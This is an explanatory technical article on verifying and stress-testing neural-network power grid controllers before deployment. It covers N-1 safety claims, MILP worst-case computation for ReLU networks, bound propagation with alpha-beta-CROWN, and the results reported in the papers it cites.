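# Verifying and stress testing learned power grid controllers before deployment

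## What must be shown before a learned policy controls a grid?

A learned grid controller is a program that operates part of an electricity network using a rule produced by training, called the learned policy, whereas a conventional controller uses a rule written by engineers. The policy is usually a neural network that takes measurements of the grid and outputs an action, such as opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting off some customers. Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the neural network tries actions on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its weights adjusted to increase the reward. This training raises the average reward but doesn't limit how badly the policy can perform in the worst case, which on a grid is a blackout.

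Anyone who wants a learned policy to control live equipment must first examine it by mathematical proof, by searching for failures or by running many tests. What the examination must show depends on what can go wrong on a grid.

### The limits a grid has to respect

An operator cannot send power from a chosen power station to a chosen town. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that power spreads over all the paths open to it, with more on the paths of lower resistance. A power flow calculation takes the output of each generator, the demand at each point and the way everything connects, and gives the flow on each line and the voltage at each node (or "bus"). The full version, AC power flow, solves nonlinear equations. DC power flow is a much faster linear approximation that leaves out voltage.

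Every line has a rating, the most power it can carry before heat damages it or makes it sag. Heating grows with the square of the current. A sagging line can arc to the ground, which Kelly and colleagues name as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. A line can usually bear an overload for a short time while operators look for a fix. Voltage has to stay within 10% of its design value, by their account, or it can collapse and bring down the system. Generation also has to match demand from moment to moment. Frequency indicates this balance. It is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and a deviation of about 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole grid.

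When a line trips, the power it carried moves to the remaining lines. If one of those overloads and trips too, its power moves in turn and can overload others. This is called a cascade, and it is how an overload becomes a blackout. Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. They therefore have to arrange the grid before a fault happens so that the next one breaks no limit. Such a loss or fault is called a contingency, and North American planning standards sort contingencies into graded categories that go well beyond single losses.

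### What a policy observes and does

Topology is the way lines, generators and loads connect, including the switch positions inside substations. Changing it costs little because the breakers already exist, and it can draw flow away from an overloaded line. A topology policy typically takes as input the loading of each line (flow divided by rating, so that 1 is the limit), generator output, demand and the current switch positions. It then opens or closes lines, or splits a substation by moving some connections from one metal bar to another, so that one node becomes two. Choosing among these actions is difficult because there are so many possible topologies. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, cite a count of 3.9 × 10¹¹ for a standard test grid with only 14 buses.

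In most of this research, the learned policy acts every five minutes because that is the time step of Grid2Op, the field's standard simulator. RTE, the French transmission operator, publishes Grid2Op as open-source software. In 2019 it also launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which teams submit policies to keep a simulated grid running. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces how the competitions grew from a 14-bus grid to a 118-bus grid and added planned maintenance, batteries and an opponent that disconnects lines.

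In voltage control, the policy reads bus voltages and adjusts reactive power through generator settings, capacitor banks and transformer taps. Reactive power is the component of alternating-current power that sustains voltage without doing useful work. Routine adjustments take seconds to minutes.

Emergency load shedding is a fast, last-resort way to restore voltage. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and keep voltage low for several seconds after the fault has cleared. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a policy to relieve this problem. The policy uses the voltages at monitored buses and the percentage of load still connected at the buses it controls to set how much more load to disconnect. The voltage recovery standard in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems*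 (2020) has deadlines at 0.33, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a policy took an average of 9.1 milliseconds per decision and met the voltage recovery criterion in 98.40% of simulated test cases.

### The system under test

A load-shedding decision has to arrive within a third of a second, which is too fast for a person to review it. The policy therefore needs safeguards in software, much like existing remedial action schemes, which trip generators automatically on set conditions. Operators do have time to review topology changes. Han and colleagues describe GridOptions, a decision-support tool for topology changes that grid operators already use in their control rooms to plan the next day's congestion relief.

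The system under test is therefore the policy together with any filters, fallback rules and operator approvals that will surround it in service. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows how much these additions can matter. Malik's shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its rating, the shield rejects the action and looks for an admissible one that changes as few controls as possible. On the 14-bus grid, with forced line outages, a plain policy without the shield lasted under 50 steps on average, while a two-level policy with the shield lasted the full episode every time.

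That comparison rests on 20 episodes, and the paper overstates the shield's protection when it describes safety as an invariant, independent of the policy's quality. The shield checks one step ahead and assumes no new disturbance in that step. It can pick a safe action only if one exists, and a policy can take a series of individually acceptable actions that lead the grid to a state where none does. Still, the experiment shows that results for a shielded system do not carry over to the bare policy, or vice versa.

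### The form of a safety claim

Written out in full, the claim that someone has to defend is this:

> For every starting state in X, every disturbance in W and every time up to T, the grid stays within the safe set S.

The claim is about the closed loop formed by the policy and the grid, in which each action changes the measurements that the next action depends on. At step t, the grid is in state sₜ, the system under test chooses an action aₜ, a disturbance wₜ arrives, and the grid moves to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ). The claim holds if the reachable set, meaning all the states the loop can enter, lies inside S.

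None of these letters has a predefined value. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that three test scenarios in the 2020 L2RPN contest began with so many overloads that the organisers later thought them infeasible. If X includes such states, every policy fails, but excluding them means someone has to explain who runs the grid when they occur.

The set of disturbances to test, W, grows quickly when outages are combined. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that look for dangerous outages. It does not test controllers, but its standard 39-bus test grid has 46 branches, which give 46 single-branch outages and 1,035 pairs, even ignoring the timing and order of the losses. Some planned tests may also produce no usable results. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tested a learned controller and its safety filters on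 20 line trips and 20 generator trips in a 140-bus model. All the generator cases ran, but the power flow solver found no solution for 19 of the 20 line trips. The paper attributes this to the solver. That may be right, but those 19 cases provide no evidence for or against the controller, so the evidence on line outages comes from a single line trip.

The episode length T matters because a policy can leave the grid in a topology that causes no trouble at noon but fails at the evening peak. Malik's episodes stop after 200 steps, which is under 17 hours in Grid2Op, while the 2020 contest ran for simulated weeks and a load-shedding test may last seconds.

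S is the easiest part to get wrong. A Grid2Op episode ends when customers lose supply or part of the network separates, but not when a line is overloaded. By default, a line trips at once if its loading exceeds 1.5 times its rating, and a milder overload trips it only after lasting more than two or three steps, depending on the environment. A controller can therefore "survive" while a line exceeds its thermal limit. The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand automatically. Van der Sar and colleagues also point out that the basic game is N-0, meaning that its rules do not require the grid to be ready for the loss of another component.

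N-1 can enter the claim through either W or S. If W includes single outages, the grid has to survive only the outages that occur. If S includes N-1, every state the policy passes through must be able to survive any single loss, which is the stricter requirement and the one operators hold themselves to.

The model f is also a choice. *PowerAgentBench-SS* uses DC power flow, which is quick and reproducible, but its results do not apply to voltage collapse.

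### Proof, search and sampling

A hypothetical case shows what different kinds of evidence can establish. Line A is loaded to 108% of its rating, and the policy responds by splitting a substation. At forecast demand, the split lowers the loading on line A to 92% and raises the loading on neighbouring line B from 80% to 94%. Actual demand may be up to 5% above or below forecast, and line loadings change in proportion to demand.

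Verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, given a stated model. Here it needs two parts. The first shows that the neural network chooses the split for all measurements in the range. The second shows that the split keeps both lines within their ratings. At 105% of forecast demand, A carries 96.6% of its rating and B 98.7%, and lower demand reduces both loadings. Together, the two parts prove that neither line is overloaded at any demand level in the range, including levels nobody simulated. But the result is narrow. B is overloaded at 107% of forecast demand, and if a third line trips and shifts another ten points onto B, it reaches 104% of its rating at forecast demand. The proof also covers only a single action, not what the policy does an hour later. Much published verification has only the first part, and often the network it covers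 imitates a power system calculation, such as whether an operating point is stable, rather than controlling a grid.

Falsification is a search for an input on which the property fails. An engineer might simulate thousands of demand levels, or use an optimiser to look for the highest loading on B. One overload refutes the claim and shows where to look for the fault. A search that finds no overload doesn't prove the claim, because the network might choose a different action in a small part of the range that the search skipped. How much confidence the result gives depends on how thorough the search was. A dense sweep leaves little room for such gaps when only one input varies, but real policies take many inputs. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Closing the Loop* that ten inputs with ten levels each already require 10 billion evaluations.

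The remaining option is to sample. Planners can draw 1,000 operating points at random from last year's records, run the policy on each and count the runs with overloads. If there are ten, the failure rate is probably somewhere near 1% on days that resemble last year's. Such a rate is useful to planners, and neither the proof nor the search supplies one, but it is an average over one mix of days. Stiasny and colleagues, who write about networks that imitate power system calculations, warn that a statistical score does not indicate how a model will behave at unseen points, and that a model can do very well on its test data and very poorly once conditions shift. This warning matters even more in a closed loop, where the policy's actions help determine which states come next.

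### Why a good average is not a safety claim

L2RPN scores are averages of this sort. In 2020, the competition tested each policy on 24 simulated weeks. For each week, a policy scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a policy that never acts, and 80 for finishing the week, with up to 20 more for cheaper operation. A policy could therefore average 60 by finishing 18 weeks and only matching the inactive policy in the other six. The winner of the robustness track, where an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, scored 59.26.

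Marot and colleagues found that nine of the 24 robustness weeks were not finished by any of the best policies. The organisers judged four of these hard but feasible with topology changes alone, and three feasible if generator changes were added. The other two looked nearly impossible with the available actions. In one of those two, the winning policy survived a severe line loss by taking 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations that the organisers considered superhuman. It then failed after a later, easier attack that a human could most probably have handled.

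The score also depends heavily on W. One policy from an earlier contest, unchanged between tests, scored 58.21 without the opponent and 19.10 with it.

Scores have since risen a great deal, at least on the small grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports a policy that survived an average of 98.43% of a 28-day month on the 14-bus grid. The standard deviation across scenarios was 515 steps, nearly two days, so some months ended well before others. The paper is inconsistent about whether the policy had trained on those scenarios. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with several grid operators, tested standard learning methods with operators' rules of thumb added. The best method averaged 99% survival on the 14-bus grid, but 29% on a 36-bus grid with maintenance and random line losses.

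Marchesini and colleagues criticize their own benchmark because even a perfect score against random losses would fall short of N-1, which covers the loss of any single element, not just those that happened to fail during the test. They argue that future environments should test every such loss or test each policy against an adversary built to find its particular weaknesses.

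## Can a network's worst output be computed exactly?

An adversary that looks for a policy's weaknesses can still miss the worst one. For neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, an optimiser can find the input in a stated set that produces the worst output and prove that no other input in the set does worse. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x and outputs y = max(0, x), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative numbers become zero. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of neurons that are on (x above zero) and off.

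Finding the worst output on a single piece is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But each piece corresponds to one combination of neurons being on or off, and a network with 150 neurons has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, although many can never occur. A solver can search the combinations without listing them all if the problem is written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

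### One neuron as four inequalities

Suppose that x certainly lies between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the neuron with four inequalities and a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ uz
- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

If z = 0, the inequality y ≤ uz becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y to be zero. Then y ≥ x allows only values of x at or below zero, so the neuron is off. If z = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y to equal x, and the neuron is on. In each case, the other upper bound on y holds automatically because x lies between l and u. The encoding therefore reproduces the neuron exactly.

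The weighted sums between layers are already linear, so a trained network becomes a list of linear constraints with one whole-number variable per neuron. The set of allowed inputs adds more linear constraints. To check a line limit, the solver maximises the line's loading. Under DC power flow with a fixed topology, loading is a linear function of generation and demand, so if the network outputs generator settings, the loading is linear in the MILP's variables. A maximum of 1 or less proves that no allowed input overloads the line.

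### Four passing tests and an overload

A small invented policy shows the whole procedure. Let d be the rise in load, from 0 (no rise) to 1 (the largest rise that planners expect). The policy responds by redispatching an amount of generation

> a = ReLU(d) − ReLU(2d − 1)

and the loading of a nearby line, as a fraction of its rating, is

> 0.7 + 0.5d − 0.4a.

Load raises the loading and redispatch lowers it. An engineer tests the policy at d = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and it passes all four tests with loadings of 0.70, 0.725, 0.75 and 0.975.

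In the MILP, ReLU(d) equals d because d is never negative, so that neuron needs no z. The other neuron has x = 2d − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. If its output is y, then a = d − y and the loading is 0.7 + 0.1d + 0.4y. The solver maximises this loading subject to y ≥ 0, y ≥ 2d − 1, y ≤ z and y ≤ 2d − z.

With z = 0, y is zero and d can't exceed 0.5, so the loading is at most 0.75. With z = 1, y equals 2d − 1 and the loading is 0.3 + 0.9d, which reaches 1.2 at d = 1. The exact worst case is therefore an overload of 20%. The neuron that switches on at d = 0.5 causes this overload by gradually canceling the redispatch, until none is left when load is highest.

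The solver can also use the same constraints to find where the overload begins. Minimising d while requiring a loading of at least 1 gives d = 7/9, or about 0.778, just past the last test. An operator could let the policy act only when d is below this value.

A test at d = 1 would have exposed the fault, and most engineers would think to run one, but with 199 separate loads there are 2¹⁹⁹ such extreme cases.

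### Why the bounds have to be tight

Solvers handle the whole-number variables with a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The maximum of this relaxed problem is never below the true maximum. If the relaxed maximum is too high to settle the question, the solver picks one z, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxed problem again in each. It drops any branch whose relaxed maximum is no higher than a value it has already achieved. When no remaining branch can beat the best value found, that value is the exact maximum. If the solver stops early, the highest remaining relaxed maximum is still a valid upper bound, though a looser one.

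The amount of branching depends heavily on l and u, because the relaxed inequalities let y rise as high as u(x − l)/(u − l). In the invented policy with d no higher than 0.5, the neuron's x lies between −1 and 0, so the neuron is off. With those bounds, the first linear program returns the true maximum of 0.75. Bounds of −10 and 10 are also valid, but they let y reach 5, and the first linear program then returns a loading of 2.75. The solver still reaches 0.75 after branching on this one neuron, but with hundreds of neurons it may take too long to be useful. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) also reports that tight bounds reduce the search space and the solving time.

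Bounds that are too tight do more harm because they produce false proofs. If someone sets u to 0.5 in the example while d can still reach 1, the constraints rule out every d above 0.75. The solver then reports a worst case of 0.975 and misses the overload. The bounds therefore need their own proofs. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation. It carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer.

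### Certifying security classifiers

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied this method to power systems. Each of their neural networks labels an operating point, such as a set of generator outputs, as safe or unsafe. In most cases, "safe" means that the point meets the N-1 rule for a chosen list of lines. Because these networks don't control anything, a proof about one covers a single prediction rather than closed-loop behavior.

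The network scores each label and outputs the one with the higher score. To check a known safe point, the MILP searches a box around it for the input where "unsafe" scores highest relative to "safe". If "safe" still scores higher there, the label is the same everywhere in the box. The MILP can also search for the nearest input at which the label changes, which gives the largest box with a guaranteed label. Certifying that a topology policy picks the same switching action throughout a range of measurements would require the same kind of comparison, with one score per action.

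Solve times depended mostly on how many of the network's weights were zero. For the 9-bus grid, the network had four inputs and three layers of 50 neurons. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis trained one version with all its weights and another with 80% of them set to zero, which lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. On the slowest question, the full version took 473 seconds and the sparse version 2.1 seconds. For a 162-bus grid with 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons, the sparse version took 22 seconds, while the solver found no answer for the full version in 50 minutes. Tighter bounds from interval arithmetic usually shortened solve times, but they lengthened the 473-second solve to 818 seconds.

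The choice of input set also affected the results. The MILP was used to find the most wind power the 9-bus networks would ever label safe, where the true limit was 277.5 MW. It first returned about 292 MW for the full network and 297 MW for the sparse one. These answers came from states with almost no load, in which another generator would have had to absorb all the wind power, which is physically impossible. Adding the balance between generation and load as a constraint lowered the answers to 271 and 267 MW.

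A correct proof about a network's output can reveal that the network misclassifies grid states. Starting from the state with the lowest generation and load, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis computed how far every input could move before the sparse 9-bus network stopped classifying the state as safe. The guaranteed region was slightly larger than the truly safe one, whose size they had estimated by dense sampling. The network therefore provably labels some insecure states as secure, an error called a missed alarm. The MILP contains the network but not the physics of outages, so it can't be used to check whether a label is right. That requires a conventional security calculation on the inputs it finds.

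The AC equations only had to supply the labels, so the researchers could use AC power flow in two other cases. On the 14-bus grid, where safe points also had to be stable against small disturbances, the classifier scored 99.8% on its test set, but labelling every point unsafe would have scored 99.0%. The classifier missed no unsafe points in the test set, but the MILP found a safe point that the classifier wrongly labelled unsafe after a 0.5% change in the inputs.

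The other AC case was harder. It used a 162-bus grid with 29 inputs, including variable wind, load and voltage settings. The network was 90.5% accurate and labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points as safe. For another 4.2% of the test points, changing the inputs by 0.1% could produce a wrong label.

The misclassified inputs can be useful for training. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them, with correct labels, to the 9-bus training set. Test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points that the network could mislabel after an input change of up to 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. Stiasny and colleagues later built this kind of feedback into a full training procedure that uses the MILP to find where the training data need more points.

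### Worst cases in optimal power flow

Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) applied the MILP method to neural networks that predict the solution to the DC version of this problem. The networks take the demand at each load as input and output a setting for each generator. This is closer to control than a safe/unsafe label, but it is still a one-shot prediction for a fixed topology.

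They used seven grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 cases with a conventional optimiser and trained five networks on 80% of them. Every network had three layers of 50 neurons, with 80% of the weights set to zero. On unseen cases, the average error in the generator settings was below 1% of the generators' range.

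The researchers then compared the largest limit violation in all 100,000 cases with the worst case the MILP found. The table gives both in megawatts, averaged over the five networks.

| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, MILP | Line limits, samples | Line limits, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 buses | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
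| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The worst violations found by the MILP were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst found by sampling, and 32.7 times as large for line limits on the 118-bus grid. On that grid, the worst generator violation was nearly a quarter of the maximum total load. The largest line overload in the 100,000 sampled cases was about 16 MW.

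Many of these violations arose because the network predicts every generator's setting except one, and that last generator has to make up the difference between predicted generation and actual demand. Small errors across the grid can therefore add up at that generator. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 of the 35 the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to its bus.

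The calculations ran on a laptop. On average, tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes and solving the MILPs took 1.4 minutes. Comparing the predictions with the true optimum took longer because the MILP also had to include the conditions that define the optimum, which add more whole-number variables. The comparison took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid and didn't finish within three hours on the 162- and 300-bus grids.

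One of the shortcuts behind these times weakens the guarantee. Venzke and colleagues fixed a neuron as on or off in the MILP if it had stayed in that state in every training and test case. This removed more than half of the whole-number variables. But a neuron that is off in 100,000 samples may still switch on at an unsampled input. In the invented example, the neuron that causes the overload is off at d = 0, 0.25 and 0.5. An engineer who tested only those three inputs and fixed the neuron as off would have computed a worst case of 0.75.

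The large violations in the table are still convincing, because each comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check. But Venzke and colleagues present the zero for line limits on the 57-bus grid as a certificate that no input overloads a line. That claim requires proof that the fixed neurons never change state, which samples can't provide.

### Why the worst cases lay at the edge

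Venzke and colleagues showed that the worst cases were at the edge of the range of loads by evaluating the same trained networks on a narrower range. When each load could vary only between 68% and 92% of its maximum, every worst case on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell to less than a fifth of its original size.

The sampling probably explains much of this. Each load varied independently, so high loads in some places mostly cancelled out low loads in others. If the 118-bus grid's 99 loads were all the same size, total demand would average 80% of its maximum with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points, and 100,000 samples would almost certainly all fall between 74% and 86%. Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread, but a day when every load peaks together would still be far from anything in the training data. Training therefore does little to constrain the network's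 behaviour at such extremes. Yet the grid has the least room for error when most loads rise at once, as they can on a cold evening.

Venzke and colleagues propose training on a wider range of loads than the network will face in use, so that the worst region lies outside the working range. Their narrowing experiment supports this, although it didn't involve training new networks on a wider range. They stopped at 100% of maximum load because the optimal power flow problem often had no solution above that level, which left no correct answer to train on. The remedy is therefore hardest to apply near maximum load, which is where a grid that has to run close to that level needs it most.

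### How hard exact verification is

Deciding whether any allowed input drives a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One of those is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the proposed solution can be a guess at which neurons are on and which are off, because a linear program will then find a matching input if there is one.

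The usual proof of hardness builds a network that evaluates such a formula. The proof must ensure that an input of 0.5, which is neither true nor false, doesn't count as a solution. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that earlier proofs had gaps of this kind, but accepts their conclusion. The problem is also hard for simpler networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks that are only four neurons wide but may be deep.

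Running the network once can confirm that an input causes an unsafe output, but nobody knows how to give every safe network a short proof of safety that can be checked quickly.

NP-completeness doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean no such method exists, but the question remains open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, says that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and it is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with a machine-checked proof.

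The refutation doesn't make grid verification any faster. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm works for 3-SAT and its close relatives but not for NP problems in general, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even on 3-SAT, the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

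Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that a particular network will be hard to verify. Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even if P ≠ NP, solvers can work well on the problems people care about. Stiasny and colleagues cite work that verified networks with more than 1,000 ReLUs in tens of seconds, after training that kept the weights sparse, but they warn that optimisation problems that include a network become nearly intractable when it has thousands of neurons.

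*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact methods are typically limited to checking moderately sized networks after training, under linear constraints. If the optimisation includes the AC power flow equations, the problem is no longer a MILP and often becomes intractable.

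## Do faster bounds scale to real grids?

A safety proof needs only an upper bound on the output that is within the limit, not the exact worst case. Bound propagation can find such a bound even for networks far too large for a MILP. But the bound may be so far above the true worst case that it exceeds the limit, and then a safe network fails to get a certificate.

### From intervals to straight lines

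Interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest value at each step. In the invented policy from the previous section, the load rise d runs from 0 to 1, the redispatch is a = ReLU(d) − ReLU(2d − 1), and the line's loading is 0.7 + 0.5d − 0.4a. The intervals are:

- ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 1.
- 2d − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2d − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- a is the difference of the two, so it lies between −1 and 1.
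- The loading is therefore at most 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.6.

The exact worst case was 1.2. The interval bound is higher because it ignores that d has the same value everywhere in the formula. A loading of 1.6 would need d to be 0 in ReLU(d) and 1 everywhere else.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps this connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's x lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), the same limit as in the relaxed MILP. The lower line is αx, for any α from 0 to 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the calculation then works backward from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper line where the neuron raises the output and its lower line where the neuron reduces it, until only the network's inputs are left in the formula. This takes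 about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training.

In the example, ReLU(d) is exactly d, so the loading is 0.7 + 0.1d + 0.4y, where y is the output of the other neuron. That neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (2d − 1 + 1)/2, which is d. Replacing y with d gives

> loading ≤ 0.7 + 0.5d,

which is at most 1.2. The bound is exact here because the upper line touches the ReLU at d = 1, where the worst case lies. At d = 0.5, the same formula gives 0.95 although the true loading is 0.75. In a network with many layers, gaps like this one can build up.

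Suppose the line also has an emergency rating for short overloads, 1.3 times its normal rating, and the policy never loads the line beyond it. The linear relaxation can prove this because its upper bound on the loading is 1.2 times the normal rating. Interval bounds can't, because theirs is 1.6 times. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that a policy is unsafe. Proving a policy unsafe requires finding an input that makes it break the limit.

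### Splitting the undecided cases

Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. Cutting the range of d at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 gives interval bounds of 0.95, 1.075, 1.14 and 1.25 on the four pieces. All are below 1.3, so even interval bounds are now tight enough to certify the policy for the emergency rating.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024, automates this kind of splitting. According to Li and colleagues, it usually starts by searching for a counterexample, following the gradient towards a violation from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole input range. If these are inconclusive, it starts a branch and bound search, discarding every piece it can certify and splitting the rest. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of pieces at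 once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The "alpha" in the name is the slope α of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds. Like a MILP solver, the verifier can also split a problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off. The "beta" stands for the multipliers that enforce the neuron's state in each case. Splitting on neurons matters for grids because grids have so many inputs that halving the range of each one would produce far too many pieces.

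### Rewriting grid limits for a verifier

Verifiers of this kind take a range for each input and check that a single output stays positive. A grid has hundreds of limits and must also satisfy the power flow equations. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) shows how to express both the limits and the equations in this form.

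To check many limits at once, they used the identity

> min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

If x is the smaller number, the ReLU is zero and the result is x. Otherwise, the ReLU equals x − y and the result is y. A few extra layers can therefore compare the generators' margins to their limits, two margins at a time, until only the smallest remains. For 68 generators, this takes 67 extra neurons. If the final output can't go below zero, no generator exceeds its limit.

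One test used a network with 1,000 ReLUs that predicts DC optimal power flow for a 300-bus grid, where each load could vary by up to 25% in either direction. Like the networks in the previous section, it imitates a calculation and doesn't control a grid over time. With the generators' limits raised by 20%, alpha-beta-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no allowed demand leads to a violation. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, hadn't finished the equivalent MILP after an hour.

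The verifier is fast, but its certificate applies to generators with 20% more capacity than the real ones. At the actual capacity limits, it found a violation in under 6 seconds, and it found another with those limits raised by 10%. The certificate also does not cover line limits.

Line limits under the N-1 rule are harder to express because the problem must include the power balance at every bus and the loss of any one line. Chevalier and colleagues moved these constraints into the quantity to be minimised, with an adjustable penalty for breaking each one. Any valid set of penalties gives a guaranteed bound, and they used gradient steps to search for the set that makes it tightest.

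The researchers tested this method only on a grid with four buses and a network with four ReLUs. Gurobi proved the network safe at all six settings of the line limits. The new bounds, computed without branching, certified it at only two. At the other four, the network was safe but the bounds were too loose to certify it. Branching might have certified it there too, but the researchers had not yet built the method into alpha-beta-CROWN.

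### Why AC power flow is harder

Under DC power flow, the flow on a line is a constant times the difference between the voltage angles at its ends. A verifier can treat this as one more linear layer. The AC equations multiply voltages together and, in their usual form, take sines and cosines of the angles, so the verifier also has to bound these nonlinear functions above and below with linear ones.

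Two quantities might each lie between 0.9 and 1.1. When both equal 1, their product is 1, but the standard linear bounds over the whole range only show that it lies between 0.99 and 1.01. Halving the width of both ranges makes the gap between the bounds a quarter as wide.

A small error in voltage can cause a much larger error in current. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* gives the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit (pu), meaning 0.0002 times a reference value. An error of 0.01 pu in the voltage across this line causes an error of about 50 pu in its current.

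Early attempts ran into these problems on small grids. Chevalier and colleagues report that worst-case calculations for AC optimal power flow took up to five hours. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) relaxes the neurons and the power flow equations together in a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. For networks that predict power flow, this gave much tighter bounds than Gurobi.

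*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended alpha-beta-CROWN to choose good splitting points for sines, products and other curved functions. The paper tested it on 23 problems from a standard AC optimal power flow benchmark, in which a neural network turns demands into a plan for the power plants. A search found a counterexample to one problem, and the verifier proved the other 22. It proved 16 without branching and up to 21 when it branched only on the ReLUs, so splitting the curved functions added just one proof to the best ReLU-only result.

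The tools can therefore express AC equations, but the inputs still have to form a box, with a separate range for each input. A box of loads includes combinations that would never occur. Li and colleagues deal with a similar problem by rewriting the property so that it is satisfied if either the state is outside the region of interest or the limit holds. An engineer could use this to exclude cases where total demand is above any plausible peak.

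The grid's response is also difficult to bound. If a neural network outputs generator settings, the resulting voltages and line flows depend on the solution to the AC power flow equations. Solvers find that solution by repeated approximation, so a verifier has no fixed formula through which to pass its bounds.

### Training a network to have better bounds

Bounds can also guide training. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues compared two designs that handle the grid's response differently. Both take the demand at each load as input and imitate a one-shot calculation.

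The "power" network outputs each generator's active power and voltage, and a conventional solver then calculates the remaining grid values. This guarantees that generation matches demand, but the researchers could certify only the generator settings, not line currents or the voltages at other buses.

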